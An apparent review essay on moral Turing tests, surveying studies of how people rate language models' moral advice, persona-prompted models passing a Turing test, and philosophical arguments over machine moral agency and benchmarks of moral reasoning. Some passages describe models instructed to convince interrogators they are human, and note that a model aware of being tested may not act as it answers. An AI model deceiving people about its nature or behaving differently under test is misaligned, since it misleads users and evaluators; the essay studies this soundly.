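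*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference for GPT-4 to its style. Aharoni and colleagues had corrected the grammar of both sets of passages and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", but had not tried to make the two sets sound alike. They point out that style and content are hard to separate, since readers work out what a writer means partly from the choice of words. Researchers could test the explanation by having a single editor rewrite both passages in each pair before anyone compared them. If participants still preferred GPT-4's, style alone could not be the reason.

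### A stronger human opponent

A few sentences by a first-year student are an undemanding standard, even when raters have picked the best of them. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Dillion and colleagues argue that a language model can therefore pass the comparative test.

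Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Scientific American consulted, advised treating such results with caution because the questions put to the column are so difficult. The researchers had no answer key, so "correct" in these results means that a solution seemed correct to the raters. If 900 people who could not have solved a dilemma themselves prefer one solution to another, they may be responding to how well it is written.

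Giving advice brings the machine a little closer to the role of subject, because it can harm somebody in trouble by advising them badly. But the raters were not in trouble, and they could not see what would have happened to anyone who followed either adviser.

### Guessing that a machine wrote it

Aharoni and colleagues asked about quality before they mentioned a computer, so they could not find out how suspicion about the source affects the judgement. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, asked about quality and source together. Qian works at Google DeepMind and the other two at European universities. They gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, which were already years old when the paper appeared. Some scenarios were dilemmas such as the footbridge, and others were trivial, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying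 a computer. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification.

New participants then read a selection of these answers. For each one, they guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, earning five cents if they were right, and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time when the answers came from people and the older model, and 71% of the time when they came from people and the newer one. The more advanced model was, if anything, easier to recognise, because its answers were pedantic and tended to repeat the wording of the question. The word "appropriate" in a justification was therefore a fairly good sign that an AI had written it.

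The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 human examples to copy and had it rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter, with a few typing errors. Detection fell below 60%, though it stayed above chance. A good part of the participants' success therefore seems to have come from length and typing errors, which have nothing to do with moral judgement. Participants still treated typing errors as a sign of a human, although the rewritten answers contained as many as the human ones.

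Participants agreed less often with answers they believed came from an AI. When the researchers sorted the answers by who had really written them, participants agreed more often with human answers to the trivial questions and with machine answers to the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push the stranger off the bridge. The preference for machine answers was statistically clear only for the newer model. So people sometimes agreed with a machine's answer while thinking a person had written it.

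Garcia and colleagues describe the effect of belief as a bias against AI. Some of it may be, but participants chose the labels "human" and "AI", so the same correlation could arise if they disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine must have written it. Garcia and colleagues themselves suggest that people may avoid giving a machine credit for an answer they like. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to assign the labels at random and test whether participants liked the same answer less when it was labelled "AI".

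Participants may also have relied on a stereotype of machines as cold calculators. They tended to disagree with justifications that used words such as "lives" and "save", and in the rewritten set they took similar words as signs of an AI. The machine's answers in that set did use these words more, so the words were of some use in identifying it. The difference was in vocabulary, though, since neither model approved of sacrificing one person for several more readily than the human respondents did, and in the personal dilemmas the newer model approved of it less. *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), a preprint about the same experiments, had described the models as more utilitarian than people, a claim that the published paper reverses. An interrogator with a few dozen answers could easily make the same mistake, since researchers with all of them did.

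### What a persona can do

GPT-4 may have failed at imitation in the 2024 study simply because nobody had asked it to imitate anyone. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, show how much such a request can matter. They staged Turing's game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online recruitment site. Each interrogator had up to five minutes to exchange messages with a human and a machine at the same time. The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The shorter set gave some background about the game and recent news, and told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer set also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

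| Machine | Instructions | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | With persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | With persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | Fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Without persona | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell the machines from people, each machine would score about 50%. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person almost three times out of four. In a later experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 scored 59% with the same persona, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

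These conversations were not restricted to morality, so they do not show how the models would do in Allen and colleagues' conversational test. However, they make it hard to treat success or failure at imitation as a measure of anything moral. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received a description of a shy teenager, but there is no reason to think the description improved its grasp of right and wrong. Similarly, GPT-4 might have fooled Aharoni and colleagues' participants more often if the researchers had told it to write like a first-year student in a hurry.

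The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and asked about things like opinions, emotions, humour and experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's style of language, and many said they could just tell. They were most accurate in the rare games where they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, though the interrogators who did this may simply have been more skilful.

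The undergraduates were somewhat better than the online participants at telling the human from the model. Undergraduates judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human 69% of the time, compared with 76% for online participants. For LLaMa, the figures were 45% and 65%. Jones and Bergen suggest that this may be because students could ask each other about campus life and current slang. A colleague has a similar advantage over a passing customer, but the students' shared knowledge helps an interrogator recognise a fellow student, not a good person.

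Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to match their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed unhelpful or sarcastic, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." Verdicts that cited a witness's lack of knowledge as a sign of humanity were among the most accurate.

In a conversation about morality, this would give the machine a reason to answer badly. If interrogators expect an AI to be patient and even-handed, a machine built to pass should be a little petty, admit to having kept a stranger's change, and lose its temper when pressed. In the comparative test, the same answers would count against it. A designer therefore has to choose which test the machine should pass. An interrogator who finds a participant's moral failings convincingly human has learned nothing about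 whether the participant really has them.

Another problem is that the instructions told the language models they were being tested. A machine that knows this is like the suspicious clerk, and its good answers are weak evidence that it would act on them. GPT-4 in the 2024 study received only the questions and a length limit, with no mention of a test. But it had nothing to lose by condemning a robber, so its answers are also weak evidence of how it would act.

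The action test would tell an interrogator more, since it requires a record of what the machine has done, but none of these experiments used it. They measured how people respond to a machine's words, and their participants never learned how the machines behaved outside the exchange. Aharoni and colleagues' participants saw only one reply from GPT-4 about each act, so they could not tell whether it would give the same verdict if asked again.

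## Whether good behaviour alone could make a machine a moral agent

Suppose a machine did far better than any in those experiments. It passed every version of the moral Turing test for years, and complete records of its work in a hospital showed that it behaved just as well when nobody was testing it. People could still disagree about whether it was a moral agent. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A lift door that reopens when a child's hand is in the way does good, but nobody thinks it reopens for the child's sake.

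Someone who thinks the hospital machine's record settles the matter could mean any of three things:

1. Good behaviour is some evidence that the machine is a moral agent.
2. Good behaviour is enough evidence to conclude that it is one.
3. Behaving well is all there is to being a moral agent.

Someone can hold that behaviour is enough evidence of moral agency and also that moral agency consists in something underlying the behaviour. Similarly, a blood test can give doctors enough evidence to diagnose diabetes, although the disease is not the test result itself.

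Few philosophers in this debate deny that behaviour can be some evidence of moral agency. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) rely on behavioural evidence in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, but they regard passing the test as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. Einar Bohn thinks passing is enough to show that a machine acts morally, while Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz think the test is inadequate. *When is any agent a moral agent?* also rejects a single litmus test and instead sets out conceptual preconditions for agency.

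Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders come closest to saying that behaviour alone makes something a moral agent. According to *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, they count something as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm and meets the formal criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The hospital machine would qualify easily, and so might software that schedules operations and learns from cancellations. Floridi and Sanders do not say that such software deserves blame, because they think responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Critics object that they have given "moral agent" a less demanding meaning without showing why anyone should adopt it. The objection seems fair, since a customer who asks whether a clerk deserves credit for returning a banknote already knows that the clerk was the source of the good deed.

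### A test that a moral machine could still fail

*The Moral Turing Test: a defense* (Bohn, 2024) defends the test as a good sufficiency test for whether an artificial intelligence acts morally. If a machine passes, it acts morally, but if it fails, nothing follows. This answers the complaint that a machine might fail an imitation test because it is more honest than people are, since a sufficiency test allows a machine to act morally and still fail.

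To refute Bohn's claim, a critic needs a machine that passes the test without acting morally. A persuasive swindler in a five-minute conversation looks like a human example, so a defender has to require a longer and more varied test. Suppose, then, that the dishonest clerk imitates an honest one perfectly, for life, and in every situation that arises. A defender could say that this clerk always acted morally, whatever the clerk secretly wanted. Kant would have said that the clerk merely acted as morality requires. Kant and the defender would be using "acting morally" in different senses, and a test of behaviour is much more likely to be sufficient for the defender's weaker sense.

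Bohn also doubts that machines are conscious. In the University of Agder's *skeptical about conscious machines*, he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor playing Hamlet, who does not become Hamlet. Anyone who combines this view with the sufficiency claim must hold that acting morally does not require consciousness, since otherwise an unconscious machine could pass the test without acting morally. A critic may ask why the comparison does not also apply to morality, since an actor who plays a saint every night does not become a saint. One possible answer is that the actor stops playing the saint when the performance ends, while the hospital machine behaves well all the time.

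Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Bohn answered in a three-page note, *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). The contrast in Proudfoot's title matters because she has long argued that most people misunderstand the purpose of Turing's own test. Her encyclopedia entry *The Turing Test* (2024) groups tests of moral agency with others that copy only part of Turing's format. If a moral test borrows the format without the idea behind it, Turing's reasons for trusting his own test may not support it.

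### If moral agency depended on the interrogator

Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, objects to the usual reading of Turing, on which a machine thinks if it behaves as a thinking thing would. This reading leaves the design of his imitation game unexplained. If Turing had wanted only to measure the machine's behaviour, he could have set it a series of tasks, without a hidden human rival or any pretence, and a gullible interrogator would measure it poorly. Turing instead asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly. In a 1948 report, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

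Proudfoot concludes that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent, as some philosophers treat colour. On a simple theory of this kind, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. Looking red to them is part of what being red is, not just evidence of it. Similarly, on this reading, Turing holds that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world. "Average" means the interrogator is not an expert on machines. The words "in the actual world" exclude an imaginary machine that looks up each reply in a gigantic table. Turing's colleague Max Newman pointed out that a computer would take thousands of millions of years to work through every variation in chess.

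On Proudfoot's account, Turing treated free will in much the same way. Ada Lovelace had written in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. Turing answered that a machine can surprise people, though he admitted that some surprises don't count, such as those caused by his own careless calculations. He was more impressed by a machine that learns from examples and then does something interesting its teacher had not expected. A teacher would give a child credit for that, and Turing thought the machine deserved the same. In Proudfoot's version of his criterion, a computer acts freely if it appears to do so to average educators while they teach it to generalise from experience.

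Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, similarly asks whether moral responsibility is a set of facts that people can discover objectively or something more subjective, such as a reaction to the agent. If responsibility and moral agency are both partly reactions, then a machine that appeared to be a moral agent to suitable interrogators in suitable conditions would be one, and no hidden fact about its inner life could make them wrong. A particular interrogator could still make a mistake, as a shopper can misjudge a tomato's colour under a red lamp.

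Proudfoot argues that response-dependent judgements can be objective if the procedure removes personal bias, so this view need not make moral agency a matter of taste or popularity. In Turing's game, the interrogator questions both contestants without seeing them, so a tendency to treat everything as human should affect both equally. Turing also thought it absurd to use a Gallup poll to find out whether machines can think.

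It is harder to say which response would matter in the moral case. An interrogator who mistakes a machine for an adult human has in effect taken it for a moral agent, because adults normally are moral agents. But rude and dishonest adults are normally moral agents too, and Jones and Bergen found that some interrogators took rudeness as a sign of humanity. So even if the interrogator's response could make the machine a moral agent, it could not show that the machine acts morally, which Bohn's test is supposed to show.

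The choice of interrogators also matters more than it does for colour. In a slave-owning society, the average person might sincerely have thought slaves incapable of moral judgement, and a theory based on average responses would make that opinion true. A defender could require interrogators to be well informed and unprejudiced, but such interrogators would want to know why the machine acts as it does, and perhaps whether it feels anything. The dispute about the machine's inner life would then return as a dispute about what the ideal interrogator ought to respond to.

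### Acting well and being good

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm considered whether the moral Turing test's neglect of inner life is a serious fault. They began with the argument that it is not, because people already judge one another's virtue by behaviour. Their example is a woman whom others call generous because "she acts out of generosity". The example undermines this argument, because acting out of generosity means acting from a certain motive, and someone who gave just as much for publicity would lack that motive.

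They added that most moral philosophers do care about the agent's reasoning, citing Aristotle's distinction between acting well and being good. They also cited James Moor's distinction between machines that can reason about ethics in a limited field and "full ethical agents", which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as people do. Even so, they concluded that engineers have to rely on performance, because it is all anyone can observe in humans or robots.

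Their own proposal shows how far performance might come apart from agency. They wanted to give a robot a logic of time and obligation based on the work of the philosopher Arthur Prior. In this logic, M means "it is possible that", O means "it is obligatory that", and F(1)p means that p will be true tomorrow. One candidate rule is:

OF(1)p → MF(1)p

A robot could use rules such as "if p is obligatory for tomorrow, then p is possible tomorrow" to compare the futures open to it and work out which it ought to bring about. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm say that a genuine ethical decision-maker must also be free to choose its own interest over what morality requires. A robot can pass the test by only representing this freedom, without having it.

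They also argue that no formal system can cover every case, because it would need a complete description of the situation and all the relevant moral rules. They illustrate this with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save either a detective or a twelve-year-old girl from drowning. It saves the detective because he is more likely to survive. The detective, who strongly dislikes robots, is sure that a human would have saved the girl.

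Gerdes and Øhrstrøm see this as a failure to respond to the particular person in need. But the detective objects to what the robot did, and a programmer could have changed that by giving more weight to a child's life. The robot would then have saved the girl without having any more inner life than before. The case is therefore weak as an argument about inner life. It works better as a warning that any set of rules will sometimes give an unacceptable answer, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm concede that human moral reasoning has the same limitation.

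### Inspecting how a machine decides

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject the assumption that observers have only a machine's performance to judge it by. Engineers can build a machine so that they can inspect how it reaches its decisions, whereas an observer cannot look inside a clerk's mind to see why the clerk returned the money.

They object to imitation even when the test concerns morally significant actions instead of conversation. Suppose a hospital wants to assess a robot that hands out medicines. If the robot passes by seeming human, its designers have a reason to make it deceptive. The test would also tolerate bad reasoning. The robot might withhold a dangerous drug only because the patient's surname resembles one on a list of cancelled orders, and an interrogator would see only that it had withheld the drug. Finally, if nurses overlook one allergy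 in a hundred, a robot that does the same could pass, even if it could have caught them all. The comparative test, in which the machine may do better than the human, avoids most of this last problem but does not help with the bad reasoning.

Arnold and Scheutz propose verification instead. The designers build the system to represent explicitly the norms on which it bases its decisions, so that people can inspect its reasoning and reliably predict from it what the system will do. In the medicine robot, one norm might forbid giving any drug to which the patient's chart records an allergy. An inspector could check that this norm blocks the drug in every case the software can represent. After an incident, the inspector could look up which norm and which facts had led to the decision, including whether the robot had relied on the surname.

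Verification of this sort has limits even for a simple robot. It can show that the robot follows the hospital's norms, but not that those norms are good. It also covers only the robot's description of the world, so a fully verified robot could still harm a patient whose allergy was missing from the chart.

Systems that learn from data are much harder to verify. A large language model's answers depend on billions of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on a list of norms that an inspector could read. A hospital could put a conventional program between the model and the patient to block any suggested dose that conflicts with the chart. An inspector could verify that program, but the hospital would then know only that certain doses never reach a patient, not how the model produces its suggestions. This approach also works only where somebody can write down the rule, and no simple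 program could check whether a message to a dying man's daughter was kind or merely evasive.

*Black Box Deployed* (2025) therefore proposes a different standard for language models. It sets aside whether they are moral agents and holds that they can be fit for morally important work without genuine moral understanding. The standard is whether a system can stand in for human moral action with enough safeguards for reliability, public trust and corrigibility (people's ability to correct it). The paper then asks whether a system that passes a moral Turing test and gives intelligible reasons afterwards has done enough to justify its actions in practice. A hospital might reasonably accept such reasons if they only have to help staff check a decision. But people often give sincere and plausible reasons that had nothing to do with what they did, so a reason given afterwards is weak evidence of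 how a decision was made.

Verification does not settle whether a machine is a moral agent either. A ten-line program could withhold penicillin from allergic patients for the right reason and keep a perfect record of its reasoning, but hardly anyone would think it was responsible for their safety. Either the program is too simple to be a moral agent or it lacks something that further programming would not supply.

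### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that what it lacks is feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but experiences nothing. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, keeps or breaks promises, and never feels sympathy or guilt. She accepts that such a creature could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm. She denies that it could be a moral agent. Her main argument runs roughly as follows:

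1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent must value or care about something.
3. Something that feels nothing cannot value or care about anything.
4. So something that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, if a robot carries a neighbour's heavy shopping without knowing what aching arms are like, Véliz thinks the weight of the bags is an instruction to it and not a reason. In her view an agent needs only some experience of pain and pleasure, so somebody who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

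Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, since people can only program it. This was a fair description of the software she had in mind in 2021, such as programs that sort job applicants. It fits current language models less well, because they often change an answer when a user points out something they had overlooked. Véliz could reply that the model is still responding only to words, but her argument would then depend entirely on the premise about feeling.

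She offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy, and she thinks this leaves them unable to appreciate morality. The example suggests that a moral agent has to care about other people. It cannot show that caring requires experience, because psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, and the example includes no creature without experiences to compare them with.

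She also has a practical worry that if people blame an algorithm for the harm it does, those who designed and used it may escape blame. Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it if it did not value freedom. This is a good reason to be careful about whom to sue, but it does not show that the machine is not an agent. Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another. Two burglars who plan a crime together can both be fully to blame, and a company could remain fully responsible for harm done by a machine that was responsible too.

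Semler disputes the premise that agency requires feeling. Semler imagines philosophers helping to build a robot that is a moral agent, with every capacity they want except phenomenal consciousness, so there is nothing it is like to be the robot. It can still have access consciousness, in which information is available to memory and reasoning, and Semler agrees that moral agency requires this. Semler argues that without phenomenal consciousness the robot could still act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, all of which moral agency requires.

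For action, Semler considers the beliefs, desires and intentions that most philosophers think lie behind an intentional act. In one example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but this belief has no particular feel. In another, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel any longing for it. To have moral concepts, the robot must do more than use the right words. It should be able to combine its concepts freely, as someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think the reverse. It should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Semler argues that none of this obviously requires experience, though some concepts, such as pain, are more closely connected with it than others.

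Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious people, so their cases can't show that a creature with no feelings at all could have beliefs. Each of a person's beliefs might lack any feeling even if such a creature could have no beliefs, just as a shop may be able to open without any one of its employees but not without all of them. Semler's case therefore rests more on the leading theories of belief, which define it by what it represents, the behaviour it explains, or its causes and effects. None of these definitions mentions experience. A critic would have to show that they leave something out, not just that a robot seems cold.

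Véliz and Semler both draw on Nomy Arpaly, who ties the moral worth of an act to the agent's reasons and concern. Véliz thinks that concern has to be felt. On a view like Semler's, the hospital machine might count as concerned if it reliably noticed when patients were in distress, gave this great weight, and went on helping them even when doing so set back its other goals. Semler does not say that any existing machine does this. Semler also requires that the machine really have the beliefs and concepts that its behaviour suggests. Two people who agreed on everything the machine had done and on how its software worked could still disagree about whether it cared, if only one of them thought that concern had to be felt.

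### What an attributor may ignore

In *On the criteria of the imitation for the artificial intelligent systems*, Thomas uses David Lewis's madman and Martian to argue that sentience is insignificant to someone making a moral attribution. Attributors who rely on conduct will treat the Martian, who flinches when hurt, as they treat other people, without asking what is inside him.

That may be right about attributors, but it does not follow that feeling makes no difference to the subject. Lewis's madman is a counterexample to that inference. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach, such as a brisk walk before breakfast, causes him pain. But he may respond only by thinking about mathematics, so a companion will probably conclude, reasonably but mistakenly, that nothing is wrong.

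The madman in this example suffers rather than acts, unlike the hospital machine, but the same gap exists for agents. A customer can judge that the clerk was right to return the second banknote without considering the clerk's motives, but those motives still determine whether the clerk deserves credit. The customer ignores them because the judgement does not depend on them or because they cannot be discovered, and in either case they remain relevant to the clerk's character.

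An attributor could likewise say that the hospital machine was right to stay with a frightened patient, whether or not it feels anything. Saying that the machine deserves gratitude for staying is a further claim. If Véliz is right, gratitude would be misplaced, even though no attributor could have known this from the machine's conduct. If Semler is right, the attributor can ignore whether the machine feels anything but still has to consider why it stayed, since it might have done so only because its instructions rewarded long visits.

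Thomas's point about attributors would extend to the subject if moral agency were response-dependent, meaning that the responses of suitable interrogators settled whether a machine was a moral agent. Then, if those interrogators could properly ignore feeling, feeling would be irrelevant to whether the machine was a moral agent. But Lewis's examples cannot establish that moral agency is response-dependent, because they concern pain, and the madman's pain does not depend on whether anybody notices it.

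## Testing the reasons behind a language model's moral answers

An experimenter can ask a language model a moral question, change one detail, and ask again in a new conversation that carries nothing over from the first. If the answer keeps changing with the detail, it depends on that detail. The clerk can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun that afternoon with a full shop instead of an empty one.

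In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, argued in *Nature* that tests of language models need comparisons of this kind. UAB Reporter (2026), which covers coauthor Joshua May's university, explains the distinction behind their proposal. A model shows moral performance if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations.

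Kant made a similar distinction between his two honest shopkeepers, but he also required a sense of duty. A model could be competent by Haas and colleagues' definition without one, and perhaps without feeling anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a stronger kind of competence, which also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and says that current models do not have it. May doubts that they have even the weaker kind, though he thinks future systems might.

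The weaker kind would still be useful. Suppose a hospital wants a model to help decide who receives a transplanted organ, but can check only a small share of its answers. If those answers are right, they are a much better guide to the rest if the model based them on the patients' needs and chances of survival than if it matched familiar phrases.

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing the reasons behind a model's moral answers. The first, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data instead of working through the case. Models have trained on the well-known dilemmas and decades of commentary about them, so a good answer about the footbridge dilemma may be little more than recall. The second, moral multidimensionality, is that many considerations bear on a case at once and alter one another's importance. The third, pluralism, is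 that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, so a single answer key may not exist, and a model may answer from incompatible moral outlooks at different times.

New questions help with the facsimile problem. Haas and colleagues offer one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Few people have probably discussed such a family, so a model has little commentary to repeat, and one that relies on a resemblance to familiar cases could easily go wrong. But a question is no longer new once it has been published, as this one has been in *Nature*.

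### Changing one detail at a time

Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but lying to protect a surprise party usually isn't. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want testers to build many such relevant and irrelevant details into each question, and to swap them in and out.

Suppose a man tells his wife that he has to work late. In some versions he is preparing her surprise party, and in others he is meeting a lover. Three imaginary models rate how wrong the lie is, from 0 to 10.

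| Reason for the lie, and day (all ratings invented) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise party, Monday | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Surprise party, Tuesday | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Affair, Monday | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Affair, Tuesday | 9 | 8 | 9 |

A tester who asked only about the affair on Tuesday would get ratings of 9, 8 and 9 and might conclude that the models were equally good. The other versions show how they differ. Model A's rating rises by 8 points when the reason changes and stays the same when the day changes. Model B condemns every lie. Model C's average rises from 2.5 to 7.5 when the reason changes, but it also rises from 3.5 to 6.5 when the day changes from Monday to Tuesday.

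Model A's ratings show that something in the wording about the man's reason affects its answer, but not that the reason itself does, because the word "party" might be enough to lower the rating. The tester could check this with a version in which the man lies so that he can take his lover to a party. If Model A still answers 1, it was responding to the word. If it answers 9, that shortcut is ruled out, though others remain. The tester can add more versions but, like Reilly setting sums for the child, can never try them all.

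A model that passed every version might still have no concern for the wife, and it might lie to its own users. But passing would give the tester good evidence that the model's verdicts follow the right features across the range tested, which GPT-4's single paragraph about a robbery did not provide.

The tester must also make a moral judgement about which details are irrelevant. Mondays would matter if the couple had promised to keep Monday evenings for each other. If the question were about keeping an overpayment, the clerk's family would consider the customer's carelessness relevant, but the customer would not. Pluralism therefore affects the design of the test as well as the marking of the answers.

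Irrelevant details have often changed real models' moral answers. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places an unrelated passage before each dilemma and joins the two with the word "Later". Zhu and Lazar report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that incidental emotional material of this kind can shift models' judgements by more than 30%, even where one option is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them.

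Some of these passages were far longer than the cases they preceded, averaging 941 characters, while the scenarios in one set averaged 57. A long and upsetting digression might confuse people too, and they certainly respond to irrelevant things, such as whether an actress has copied their facial expressions. So a shift of this size is evidence that a model's competence is unreliable, but it does not show that the model has none. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable.

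### Finding the relevant facts unaided

A tester who writes "he lies to his wife" has already picked out the fact that matters. In life, someone has to notice that fact before judging it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to notice such facts moral sensitivity, and reports two experiments that tested whether models have it.

The first used 12 short cases from earlier research. Six models and a group of people without philosophical training identified the features that mattered in each case, explained how much each mattered and why, reached a conclusion, and listed any other information that would help. For each case, the researchers kept the best of several human answers. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

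For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words, and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time three of the six models did worse than the untrained people at finding the relevant features, and the other three did about as well.

The differences were small. The researchers used a statistical model to score each competitor, with the untrained people set at 0. The gap between two scores determines the chance that one competitor's answer beats the other's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest at this task, scored −0.35, so its chance of beating the human answer was 1/(1 + e^0.35), or about 41%. DeepSeek's model scored −0.14, for a chance of about 47%.

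The cause of the decline is also unclear. The cases in the second experiment contained more irrelevant facts than those in the first, but they were also new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. A third set of new cases without the irrelevant facts would help separate the two explanations. All six models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

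The philosophers did no better than the untrained people on any task. Perhaps moral philosophy does not help anyone spot what matters in an everyday quarrel, or perhaps it does and the people comparing the answers could not tell. If they couldn't, their opinion of the models is less informative too.

A model that finds the relevant facts and shares most people's values may still fail to work out what those values require. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) argues that testers have concentrated on the values and neglected how models apply them. For example, a model might rank honesty very highly but be unable to tell whether a receptionist is being dishonest in calling a doctor who is eating lunch "unavailable".

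### Marking the reasons instead of the verdict

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that tested models' moral abilities. All but one examined the models' verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, often the opinions of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most difficult moral questions, so matching a majority proves little.

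One proposal is to expect a model to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect of one another. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. This standard doesn't require one correct answer to every question, but someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends.

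*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to grade models' moral reasoning on a large scale. This standard test contains 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has kindly cooked. In others, an AI system has to act, such as by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about these cases should include or avoid, and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. Another language model then checked each answer against the criteria. A response that met every positive criterion and no negative one would score 100.

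Chiu and colleagues wanted the criteria to reward good reasoning whichever side it took. To check this, they had experts write analyses of 30 dilemmas and other experts write equally careful analyses that reached the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the scoring formula, where 1 is perfect. These similar averages are good evidence that the criteria did not favour one side. The criteria were also demanding, since experts trying to write well scored far below 1.

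The researchers then marked the reasoning that 14 models wrote before giving their final answers.

| What the criteria covered | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% |

The models did best at avoiding harm, perhaps because their developers trained them hard to do so. But a text can also satisfy a criterion that forbids something just by leaving that thing out. The models did worst at explaining how competing considerations fit together, and neither their mathematical nor programming ability predicted how well they did.

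Zhu and Lazar reanalysed this benchmark in June 2026 and reached a much more favourable view of the models. The philosophers had written lists of criteria while the models had written essays, so Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the philosophers' task. The models' lists covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' criteria by weight, whereas essays by the same models had scored between 68.2 and 71.9 on the same cases. The models could therefore produce many considerations that they had left out of their essays.

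Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the criteria in the public half of the benchmark were too specific. The philosophers had been told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. In an invented example, a criterion for the friend's meal might require an answer to mention the hours the friend spent cooking, when a good answer could discuss the friend's feelings without doing so. After Zhu and Lazar had language models rewrite the faulty criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

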